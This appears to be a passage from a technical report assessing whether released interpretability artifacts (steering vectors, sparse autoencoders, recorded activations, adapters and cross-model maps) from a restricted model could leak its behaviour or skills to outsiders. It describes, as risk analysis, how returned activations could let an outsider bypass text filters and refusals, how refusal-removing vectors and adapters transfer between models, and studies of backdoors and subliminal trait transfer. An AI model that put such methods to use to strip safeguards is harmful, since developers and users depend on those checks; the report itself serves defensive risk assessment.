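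Recordings are even less useful for longer answers. A token's activation depends on all the text before it, so a recording no longer matches once the base model writes a different word. Activations for the prompt alone might still help, but the evidence is mixed. In some tests, Sharma and Trivedi patched only the prompt, and Llama-2-7B kept refusing at every patching depth, although patching throughout the answer had nearly eliminated its refusals. Emergent misalignment was easier to suppress with prompt-only patching, at least in the first two-thirds of the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar effect from making a misaligned model's prompt activations more like the base model's, and describes the evidence as weak but consistent.

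Activations recorded from a restricted model's system prompt could work on new questions. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that chat services often place before the user's message. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those for the system prompt are the same whatever question follows and need to be recorded only once. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites work by Loos and Eberle in which exchanging such stored states between fine-tuned and base models transferred behaviour, mainly through the system prompt and the fixed markers around each turn. Such a recording acts much like a learned prefix, and should have the same trouble with anything that requires new attention patterns.

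Laubrock's own experiments suggest that judgments about a text are harder to record. He swapped activations between base models and their post-trained versions on questions such as whether a negated statement is true. Several base models answered these badly even though their activations contained the information, and post-training fixed the answers. From the middle layers onward, the activations at the tokens after the statement carried the fix, not those at the statement itself. The activations at those later tokens depend on the statement, so a recording made with one statement would not work for another.

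If a service returned activations on request, an outsider could use it to patch from the running fine-tuned model. They could send any prompt, insert the returned activations into the base model, and repeat this for each new token. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activation takes 8 KB per token, so a 1,000-token answer would need only about 8 MB.

Activations may give an outsider little extra if the company already sells the model's ordinary text answers. They matter more if the company relies on filters that check the text, because the outsider's own copy of the base model would write the final words, which would never pass through those filters. Refusals might also fail as a safeguard if the layers that complete a refusal come after the point where the service takes its activations, because the base model's later layers could produce the answer instead.

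Returning less than the full activation might not solve this. In the month experiment, 16 values per question were enough to recover more than four-fifths of the gap. It would be safer to limit users to a fixed set of prompts, which would make the service equivalent to a recording, or to return only averages over many prompts. With unrestricted prompts, an outsider could also collect as many pairs of inputs and activations as the service allowed and train the base model on them.

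## Dictionaries and recorded activations, used directly and as training targets

Unlike steering vectors, dictionaries and recorded activations are large enough to hold everything a fine-tuning run added. An outsider could apply a dictionary to the base model without changing its weights, or train the weights using a dictionary or recordings as targets. Training could in principle recover more, because it avoids the limits of a fixed vector.

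### What an SAE's encoder and decoder store

For each feature, an SAE stores a detector and a direction. The detector is one row of the encoder, and it turns an activation x into a number z that measures how active the feature is. The direction d is one column of the decoder, and the feature adds zd to the rebuilt activation.

Suppose a restricted model has learned a laboratory method, and one feature is active whenever the next step is to heat the mixture. The feature's detector works because the model's earlier layers have already computed which step comes next and added the result to the residual stream. The dictionary doesn't include those layers, so on the base model's activations the same detector can find only what the base model's own layers have added. An outsider could add d by hand at the right moment, but would need to know the method already to identify that moment.

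In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steer with a feature by holding it at a chosen value a on every token. This changes the activation x to x + (a − z)d, where z is the feature's original value and d is its direction. The method is slightly more flexible than adding a fixed vector because the amount added depends on the input, but the change always lies along d. The dictionary doesn't connect features with one another, so a rule such as "when this feature is active, switch on that one" has to come from the model's layers or from the outsider.

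The encoder also gives misleading results on anything other than an ordinary activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, made a steering vector for willingness to accept correction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and ran it through a public SAE. The most active feature had a value of 95.04. When they put in a vector of zeros, the same feature had a value of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same. Ordinary activations contain a large constant part, which the encoder's biases cancel. A steering vector lacks that part because it is the difference between two averages, so the biases activate features by themselves.

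An SAE also can't give a feature a negative value, although about half of the features active on the prompts were more active on those without the behaviour. A developer who used an SAE to check what a difference vector contained before publishing it could therefore be badly misled. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on both sets of activations and then subtracting the results, but they had not yet tested this.

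### How well base-model dictionaries fit fine-tuned models

Anyone can train a dictionary on the base model. If that dictionary already describes the fine-tuned model well, a private dictionary offers an outsider few new directions. In tests, base-model dictionaries have mostly described chat models well. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with a base-model SAE's reconstructions raised the error in predicting web text by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which writes by filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. The base model's SAE and the chat model's own SAE were nearly interchangeable in the chat model, except at the deepest layer tested.

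The LessWrong post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* gives more detail on where transfer fails. The researchers had to exclude unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Transfer failed in Gemma v1 2B because chat training had changed that model's weights far more than usual. Small mismatches take little training to repair. Training the base Mistral-7B SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations made it about as good as a chat SAE trained on 800 million.

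*Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, offers a possible reason. Fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly a model uses its existing features, while adding some new ones that have little effect on the next word. That would explain why, in its tests, base SAEs did worse at rebuilding activations accurately than at preserving the model's predictions.

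However, an average over ordinary text can hide important changes. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), base SAEs and SAEs trained further on chat conversations gave similar prediction errors, but the base SAEs reconstructed the direction behind refusals less accurately, with a cosine of 0.86 compared with 0.98. A narrow skill that appears once in a million tokens would hardly affect any of these averages.

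A stronger reason for caution about a good fit is that one dictionary can fit two models with very different abilities. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set half the weights of Gemma 3 1B to zero. This ruined the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020. Yet a public SAE made for the intact model missed only 2.4% of the variation in the damaged model's activations, compared with 1.1% before. A base SAE's good fit to a restricted model is therefore weak evidence that the base model shares the restricted model's skills.

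An outsider probably couldn't find what the fine-tuning added by comparing the private dictionary with one trained on the base model. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points, they could match fewer than 4% of the features. Nearly every feature in the private dictionary would therefore look new, whether or not fine-tuning had created it. The comparison would be much easier if the developer had made the private dictionary by training a public one a little further, as in the Mistral repair, because each feature would probably keep its place in the list.

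### Features that only the chat model has

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder and colleagues tested whether its chat-only features affect what the chat model writes. They took middle-layer activations from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, added selected features in the amounts the crosscoder had found, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Then they measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

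Adding every feature closed 59% of the distance between the models over whole answers, and 78% over nine tokens near the beginning. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate features closed 50% and the other half closed 6%, so the crosscoder with the improved sparsity rule had ranked the features well. But over whole answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference as the features did, and publishing the dictionary would leave that part out.

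Much of the effect also came from the few markers in the text that separate the user's turn from the model's. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

An outsider with only a published crosscoder couldn't repeat this test, because the encoder needs the chat model's activations to calculate how much of each feature to add, and the later layers in the test belong to the chat model. The outsider would still get directions to steer with and a fairly readable account of what the fine-tuning taught. This crosscoder's features included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's feelings and several for different grounds for refusal. Minder and colleagues warn that the method can't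 distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. This matters a great deal to an outsider because the base model already has the old features.

### Steering with features, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ordinary requests. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

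| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (small trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | 0.676 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of the published labels didn't help; that method scored 0.157. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to the labels, which often describe a single word when the feature represents something broader.

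Later results are better for SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by a measure based on the model's confidence in its next token improved steering in three models, though the gain was smallest in the largest, Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using tagged posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. Using the best matches, they brought SAE steering close to the LoRA score on AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

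Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier in that they kept only the feature-label pairs that matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts and looked for a feature to match each one. Jørgensen and Hansen's result therefore shows that a dictionary contains some good steering vectors, but not that it has one for every concept an outsider might want. An outsider who needs only one working feature could still benefit.

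Both studies used concepts the model already had, such as baseball, and an outsider can put those in a prompt. A feature is more useful when the base model refuses the prompt, or when nobody outside the company knows what to ask for. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that steering could bring out dangerous abilities a public model already has, but they consider the added risk insignificant compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

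There is less evidence on skill. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's mathematics in languages where it does worse than in English. They looked for SAE features that were prominent in correct English solutions and never prominent in failed attempts at the same problems in the other language. They then added those features, in fixed amounts, while the model worked in that language.

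On 311 competition problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 56.9% in English. Steering raised its score from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai, from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean and from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese. This closed 11%, 42% and 41% of the gap to English, but amounts to only 3, 10 and 11 more problems solved. In Vietnamese, random features did better than the selected ones, scoring 52.3%. The selection also relied on knowing which benchmark problems the model had solved. Both the dictionary and the skill came from the model being steered, so the gain was elicitation and doesn't show that features from a restricted model could give a base model a skill it lacks.

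### Training with a dictionary in place

The SAE-guided training that Wang and colleagues developed, which they call SAE-Tuning, uses a dictionary to change the weights. It has four steps:

1. Run a source model on questions with their answers, but no worked solutions, and train an SAE on the activations at one layer.
2. Freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of the target model, so that the later layers receive the rebuilt activation instead of the real one.
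3. Train an adapter on the target model to make its predictions with the SAE in place match its predictions without it.
4. Remove the SAE and keep the adapter.

An outsider with a restricted model's SAE could skip the first step. The finished model would work on new questions without the SAE or the restricted model.

Wang and colleagues report that the method retains over 97% of the performance of an RL-trained model, for about $1 and 20 minutes of training. The unmodified base model already reaches about 86% by the same measure. The 97% figure comes from the version whose SAE was trained on the base model itself, so the cheap result that drew attention to the method didn't require a restricted model.

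They also trained SAEs on checkpoints saved during the RL run, so we can see whether the source model matters. The table gives the average score on six tests for SAEs that started from a public dictionary and those trained from scratch. The base model scored 41.18 and the RL-trained model 48.16.

| Source of the SAE | Public SAE, trained further | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.73 | 48.06 |
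| After 1 step of RL | 47.98 | 47.69 |
| After 10 steps | 44.43 | 45.26 |
| After 50 steps | 46.93 | 49.31 |
| After 100 steps | 49.46 | 48.88 |
| After 500 steps | 48.43 | 45.77 |
| After 2,000 steps (the RL-trained model) | 47.28 | 47.36 |
| After 3,000 steps | 45.11 | 47.20 |

On this evidence, the SAE transfers nothing measurable from the RL run. In the left column, an SAE from the RL-trained model scores higher than one from the base model, 47.28 to 44.73, but the right column reverses the order. The first two rows should be almost the same experiment, because a single step of RL barely changes a model, yet they differ by more than three points in the left column. The four results in those two rows average 47.1, as do the twelve results below them.

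On a second dataset, the RL-trained source scored slightly higher, with 48.75 and 48.95 compared with 47.41 for the base model. This gap is smaller than the effect of moving the SAE to a different layer, which changed the average by up to four points on the first dataset. Two of the six tests also have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by about half a point.

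It is less clear why the method works. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions made the model worse, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the SAE is essential. But the two runs also had different objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to answer without reasoning, which could easily harm a reasoning model. SAE-Tuning trains it to keep its own predictions when a slightly inaccurate copy replaces one layer's activations. A useful control would insert random noise, or an SAE with scrambled features. The closest published result used a public SAE without further training and reached 44.99, recovering 55% of the gap.

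The base model here was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had learned to reason before any of these experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about a restricted model with an ability that its base model lacks. In that case an SAE from the restricted model might matter more, but step 3 would still train the adapter only to preserve the base model's predictions, which don't reflect the missing ability.

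### Training towards a described arrangement

The geometry-trained adapter that Todd and colleagues made for month arithmetic needed neither an SAE nor a fine-tuned donor. Its target was a short mathematical description of the circles on which the model, somewhat imprecisely, places numbers. In the ideal arrangement, the number v on a circle of period T sits at the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)).

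For "four months after June", the offset 4 belongs at (−0.81, 0.59) on the circle of period 10, and June, the sixth month, belongs at (−0.81, −0.59).

Todd and colleagues used circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the month and the offset, which together take up only 14 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 18. They rotated the ideal circles to match the model's existing ones, then trained an adapter at an early layer to move the average activation for each number to its position on the rotated circles. A second term in the objective controlled how widely the activations for individual questions spread around that average.

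The objective didn't include the model's answers, yet this adapter scored 73.3%, slightly better than the adapter trained on correct answers. In the line-breaking task, training on the correct breaks reduced the average error to 4.6 characters, and geometric training achieved 70% of that improvement.

An outsider would need unusually little information. One sentence could give the layer number and the list of circles, and the outsider could find the circles by training small probes on plain addition in the base model. A company that found a similar arrangement in a restricted model and described it in a research paper would be publishing a possible training target, even if it released no vectors, dictionary or activations. Patching sharper circles into the base model had almost no effect, so an experiment that tried only patching would have underestimated how useful the description could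 be.

The experiment leaked nothing, because the circles came from published research on the public model. Month arithmetic is also easy to check, so anyone could have trained on the answers instead. The method would be more valuable where an outsider can label the questions but doesn't know the answers, because its objective needed only the numbers in the question. Even then, the outsider would need a way to choose the settings. Todd and colleagues tried many configurations and needed correct answers to judge which was best.

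A target as simple as a circle is also unusual. Numbers, months and positions in a line have a natural order, and researchers had already worked out how this model represents them. Nobody has a comparable formula for planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program.

### Training on recorded activations

An outsider could use recorded activations without a formula, by running the base model on the recorded inputs and adjusting its weights until its activations match those in the file. Engineers have long used this method, called hidden-state distillation, to compress large networks into smaller ones, usually while also training on the large network's outputs. Here the two models would have the same shape, which makes matching simpler.

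How much can transfer depends heavily on which layer was recorded. With recordings from layer 17, the outsider can train only the layers up to that point, because the file contains nothing to show what the later ones should do. Matching the recordings perfectly would produce the same model as joining the restricted model's first 17 layers to the base model's remaining ones. Sharma and Trivedi's stitching experiments therefore suggest that, at best, refusal could transfer from a middle layer but a planted backdoor probably could not.

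If fine-tuning left the output matrix nearly unchanged, the base model's copy of that matrix can turn each activation recorded at the last layer into a probability for every possible next token. The recordings would then amount to the restricted model's full predictions at every position in the recorded text. A chat service normally reveals less than this, and training on a model's predictions is a standard way to copy the model.

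What the recordings can teach depends on the text. A short calculation makes this more precise. Let the base model's weights be θ and the restricted model's θ + δ. If δ is small, the two models' activations on a given input differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how much each weight affects the activation. One small training step on the squared difference moves the base model's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. Multiplying this by δ, to see whether the step leads towards the restricted model, gives

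δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. So at first the training can't lead away from the restricted model, whatever the text is about. It makes progress only if Jδ is not zero, meaning that the fine-tuning changed the activations on that particular text. Any part of δ that has no effect there gives no training signal.

The calculation covers only small changes and the start of training, and it requires the two models to share their starting weights. But it explains why training on recordings from cooking pages may teach a model nothing about a chemistry procedure, since the weights that store the procedure may have no effect on those recordings. A change in tone or preference that affects the model everywhere would also appear in the cooking recordings, just as narrow fine-tuning left traces on unrelated web text.

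The amount of data would not be an obstacle. For Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activations over 100 million tokens, as many as some crosscoders use, take up about 800 GB. But if the recorded text includes the restricted model's worked solutions, the outsider may hardly need the activations, because the text alone would serve as a training set.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model with a preference for cats write lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those lists began to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. Its teacher and student were the same public model, except that the teacher was instructed to love a certain animal. The researchers kept only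 properly formatted numbers, trained an adapter on 10,000 examples and then asked the student about its favourite animal.

The effect was often strong, but it depended heavily on the system prompt and on the adapter's rank, which determines how many weights the adapter has. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's answers mentioned a wolf after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

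| System prompt in training and testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default in both | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default in training, none in testing | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" in both | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |

With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Nief and colleagues think an adapter of the right size reproduces the teacher's number patterns by taking on the preference behind them, while other settings lead to a different solution. They also traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Switching the adapter on only at that word preserved most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed most of it. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

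They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That makes accidental transfer less worrying, but an outsider trying to recover a behaviour can choose the system prompt and test every rank. Knowing what to look for would be harder, since someone who had never heard about the wolves would have no reason to prefer rank 32 to rank 256.

Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the signal comes from the few tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training stopped the transfer. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the student learns only from differences between the models. Recorded activations would contain far more of these differences than a list of numbers does, because each token comes with thousands of values instead of one sampled choice, and small shifts are visible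 even when both models would write the same word. Training on activations might therefore pass on traits more reliably, though it might just teach the student to match the recorded text.

These experiments passed on a liking for an animal the student already knew about. They provide no evidence that unrelated data can carry a skill or a set of facts, and the calculation suggests this is much less likely. The teacher's weights were unchanged, so the results apply only indirectly to a fine-tuned model. None of the studies described here ran the experiment closest to what an outsider would do with a file of a restricted model's activations, which is to train a base model on the file and then test it on new problems.

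## Transfer to a model other than the original base

A released artifact affects one public model if it works only in the base model it came from, but it could affect many if it also works in models of other sizes and from other developers, including some larger than the one the developer fine-tuned.

An outsider can't directly add a steering vector from one model to a different model. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's activations. Even when the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model is usually unrelated to the hundredth in another. The common solution is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's.

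### Learning a map

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a simple map is enough for models that share a tokenizer and similar training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and store their activations at layers of similar relative depth.
2. Find the matrix A and the constant p that bring Ah + p closest to the recipient's activation, where h is the donor's activation on the same text.
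3. Convert the steering vector v with the same map: v′ = Av + p.
4. Rescale v′ and add it to the recipient's activations.

The constant p in step 3 is questionable. A steering vector is usually a difference between two activations, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that p cancels when one mapped activation is subtracted from another. For example, if the map doubles a number and adds 5, activations of 3 and 1 become 11 and 7. Their difference goes from 2 to 4, but applying the full map to 2 would give 9. Keeping p would add the same extra vector to the recipient's activations for every concept, so Sadeghi and Becker use v′ = Av.

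### Whether an outsider could build the map

Step 1 requires running the donor, which an outsider can't do if the donor is restricted. But the restricted model's base is public, and fine-tuning barely changes the direction of most activations, so the base model can stand in for it. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. They take the difference between a small model's post-trained and base versions, but learn the map between the small base model and a larger base model. Someone with only the published difference vector and the two base models could do the same.

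A donor without a public base would be safer, unless its developer also published recorded activations and the texts that produced them. The outsider could then run any public model on the same texts and learn a map from the donor's activations to that model's. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) learns its maps from 1,030 varied prompts, using one activation per layer for each prompt. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a file of those activations would be small, at about 8 MB per layer.

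A map learned in this way from 1,030 of the base model's activations sends to zero any part of a vector that is at right angles to all of them. If fine-tuning had given the restricted model a new direction, the base model's activations would contain little of it, and the map would lose most of it. The method therefore better preserves vectors built from directions the base model already uses, and other models are more likely to have equivalents of those directions.

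### Refusal, sentiment and other behaviour

Bello and colleagues mapped steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Vectors from the 2B model made the 9B model mention dogs, write in capitals or continue in French. A vector that suppresses refusals worked about as well after mapping as one made in the recipient model, though the test used only 15 answers at each steering strength. On multiple-choice questions about the model's preferences, mapped vectors and the 9B model's own vectors had closely correlated effects on most tasks.

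Sadeghi and Becker ran a stricter test across model families, using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen3.5-9B. They learned each map from 12,800 neutral texts. They then compared the mapped vector with the recipient's own, setting the strengths so that both vectors disturbed the recipient's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and positive sentiment, mapped vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. For getting a model to admit that it didn't know an answer, they kept 30% to 79%. Some of this loss may come from the maps, which accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. An outsider who learns a map from ordinary web pages could have the same trouble with a specialised subject.

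Better maps reduce the loss. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lets each layer of one model draw on several layers of the other, in proportions that depend on the input. It tests 42 pairings of seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The activation in the other model closest to the mapped one came from the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for Command-V's maps. Vectors that suppress refusals also worked better through the new maps on three sets of harmful requests.

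Models match surprisingly closely at the level of single words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. For each of 56 pairings of models from different families, they learned a rotation between the two models from 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The side effects of a mapped vector on other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the recipient model's own vector. A vector from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, also made a Qwen model that takes images as input describe a dog as an elephant.

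The benefit of vectors mapped from another model was unclear in an experiment by Agarwal on 20 pairings of five models, cited in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026). The mapped vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between the mapped vectors and the models' own was not statistically significant.

In all of these experiments, the recipient model could already produce the behaviour. Nearly all of the vectors came from contrasting prompts or single words, so an outsider who knew which behaviour to look for could make such a vector directly in the recipient.

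### Moving an adapter's effect

Command-V transfers the effect of an adapter, rather than a fixed vector, from a donor model to a recipient. The adapter is a small network that changes the donor's activations at the end of the prompt, by an amount that depends on the activation. At each chosen layer, the method translates the recipient's activation into the donor's coordinates, computes the change the adapter would make there, translates that change back and adds it to the recipient's activation.

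Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained adapters to make the chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction or role play. They then used each adapter in both models, which allows a rare direct comparison of an artifact's effects in its original model and in another.

| Adapter trained on | Used in | Successful attacks, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
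|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3B | 31.3% → 12.2% | 3.2% → 8.6% |
| 3B | 8B | 36.9% → 20.4% | 1.4% → 4.5% |
| 8B | 8B | 36.9% → 28.6% | 1.4% → 2.3% |
| 8B | 3B | 31.3% → 16.4% | 3.2% → 14.5% |

The 3B adapter worked somewhat less well in the 8B model than in its own, while the 8B adapter worked better in the 3B model. The transferred adapters also caused more refusals of harmless requests than each model's own adapter, so some of their success against attacks may come from refusing more requests in general.

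Adapters that remove refusals also transferred. Most recipient models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests before receiving an adapter, and many answered 20% to 80% afterward. Transfer was strongest between models in the same family, and no adapter worked well on Gemma 2 2B.

An outsider could build these maps, because building them requires only the donor without its adapter, which in this report's scenario is the public base model. Computing them took about six seconds on a laptop. A published adapter already gives outsiders the restricted model, so Command-V only changes how many other models the adapter can affect.

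### Skill across model sizes

Balasubramanian and colleagues report the strongest transfer of a skill. They subtracted Qwen3-4B-Base's activations from those of its post-trained version and mapped the resulting vector into Qwen3-14B-Base. This raised the larger model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%, so the vector produced 152% of the gain from post-training.

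They also made a vector from Qwen1.5-14B's activations with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Moving it to Qwen1.5-7B raised the smaller model's score on the MATH competition problems from 8.0% to 20.1%. The 7B chat model scored 18.2% when prompted to reason step by step.

A fixed vector from a 4B model is unlikely to have taught a 14B model any mathematics. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens abilities the recipient gained in its original training, and that abilities it lacks need further training. The gains therefore come from eliciting existing abilities, as do most gains from vectors within one model. The researchers chose the strength and other settings by testing on separate problems, so an outsider would need some problems with known answers. Preliminary tests of step-by-step reasoning across model families also showed gains.

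Relative gains were typically larger for transfer from small models to large ones than in the other direction. This is a concern for developers because a vector from a modest restricted model could improve a public model that was already more capable.

Command-V had a similar effect with adapters trained on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions. The recipient models wrote more reasoning before answering, and the largest improvement on multistep arithmetic was 50%, in Qwen2.5 3B. The test asked for answers in a short JSON format, which tends to discourage reasoning, so the recipients probably already had the skill. The adapters also caused up to 28.8% of responses to break the required format and some to be in the wrong language.

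### Steering with expert models

In *EXPERTSTEER*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that their method transfers specialist knowledge. They used models fine-tuned for medicine, finance or mathematics as experts, and found the direction in each expert's activations that best distinguished examples in its field from other text. They then added it as a fixed vector to three general chat models. The table gives average scores before and after steering, with the gap recovered in brackets.

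| Recipient | Medicine (expert 76.6) | Finance (expert 60.0) | Mathematics (expert 58.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 → 57.0 (20%) | 46.0 → 51.5 (39%) | 51.4 → 54.9 (49%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 54.0 (16%) | 65.5 → 70.9 (no gap) | 55.1 → 57.3 (63%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.2 → 32.2 (2%) | 37.2 → 39.5 (10%) | 37.9 → 39.3 (7%) |

These gains probably don't come from transferred knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than five points in finance even though it was already better at it than the expert. Since a fixed vector can't supply a different fact for each question, it more likely makes the recipient treat a question as, say, a medical one, which would help it use what it already knows.

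When the expert and the recipient have activations of different lengths, a small network converts the vector to the recipient's length. Wang, Wu and colleagues train this network only to compress and rebuild the expert's activations. The training doesn't use the recipient, so there is no reason to expect the converted vector to point towards the recipient's version of the same concept. They also used a small development set to choose the strength and the number of layers from 90 combinations. With that many options, some random vectors might also raise the score.

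Some evidence does suggest that the source of the vector matters. On medical exam questions, a vector made from Llama-3.1-8B itself raised that model's score from 61.0 to 63.0, while the expert's vector raised it to about 66. Random vectors tuned in the same way would be a better control, though. An outsider couldn't repeat the whole procedure with a restricted expert, because both the vector and the conversion network require the expert's activations. But if the developer published the finished vector, anyone could add it to a model of the same width.

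### Tests with planted knowledge

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried Command-V on an adapter trained on fictional facts, which no recipient could have known. The recipient gained almost nothing. The donor had improved only modestly, so there was little to transfer, but the result fits the theory of fixed vectors and small adapters.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, designed a task called "corrupted capabilities", in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. The task tests whether a model can keep the knowledge without the backdoor. Success would show that an intervention can separate the two, but not that a vector can carry knowledge into a model that lacks it, because the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. In their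 other tasks, they transferred vectors that removed backdoors or made models refuse harmful prompts, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They mainly used nonlinear maps, and Bello and colleagues describe Oozeer and colleagues' results with affine maps as mixed or negative.

Oozeer and colleagues also learned maps between base models and their fine-tuned versions that switch between the two models' behaviour. Publishing such a map would be risky because, although learning it requires the fine-tuned model's activations, anyone could then apply it to the base model on new prompts. Its output changes with the input, so it avoids the main limit of a fixed vector and is closer to an adapter. However, it could only use information already in the base model's activation, which makes it a poor way to carry new facts.

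### Moving a dictionary

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs between models of different sizes in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They learned one map to convert the recipient's activations to the donor's coordinates, where the SAE processes them, and a second to convert the result back. Because each map is only a multiplication and an addition, they could fold both into the SAE's weights to make a new SAE for the recipient.

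The transferred SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the recipient. One reason is that an SAE built for 2,304-dimensional activations can describe at most 2,304 of the recipient's 3,584 dimensions. The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training, cutting the compute needed to train a good SAE for the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%. SAEs need much less adjustment when transferred between the base and chat versions of the same model.

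Single directions transferred more easily than whole dictionaries, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues mapped vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another European language. The vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly.

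This unevenness offers some protection for specialised subjects, since a rare technical concept may have no good match in another model. However, the donor had learned the tested features from ordinary text. Moving them let the recipient detect or promote a concept but gave it no new facts about that concept. To move a restricted model's dictionary, an outsider could again learn both maps using that model's public base.

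### Compared with the original base model

Behaviour usually transfers less strongly and less predictably to another model than to the original base. Difference vectors added to their own base models recovered more than 100% of the gap in giving in to cues and in answering harmful requests, while Sadeghi and Becker's mapped vectors kept 44% to 93% of an effect. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second is measured against the effect of the recipient's own vector, which may be small.

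For skill, it is even harder to compare transfer between models with transfer within a single base model. The 152% result from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B is higher than most results within a single base model, but the gap was under seven points, and the larger model was already more capable. Sinii and colleagues' vectors often lost most of their benefit when moved between closely related models without a map.

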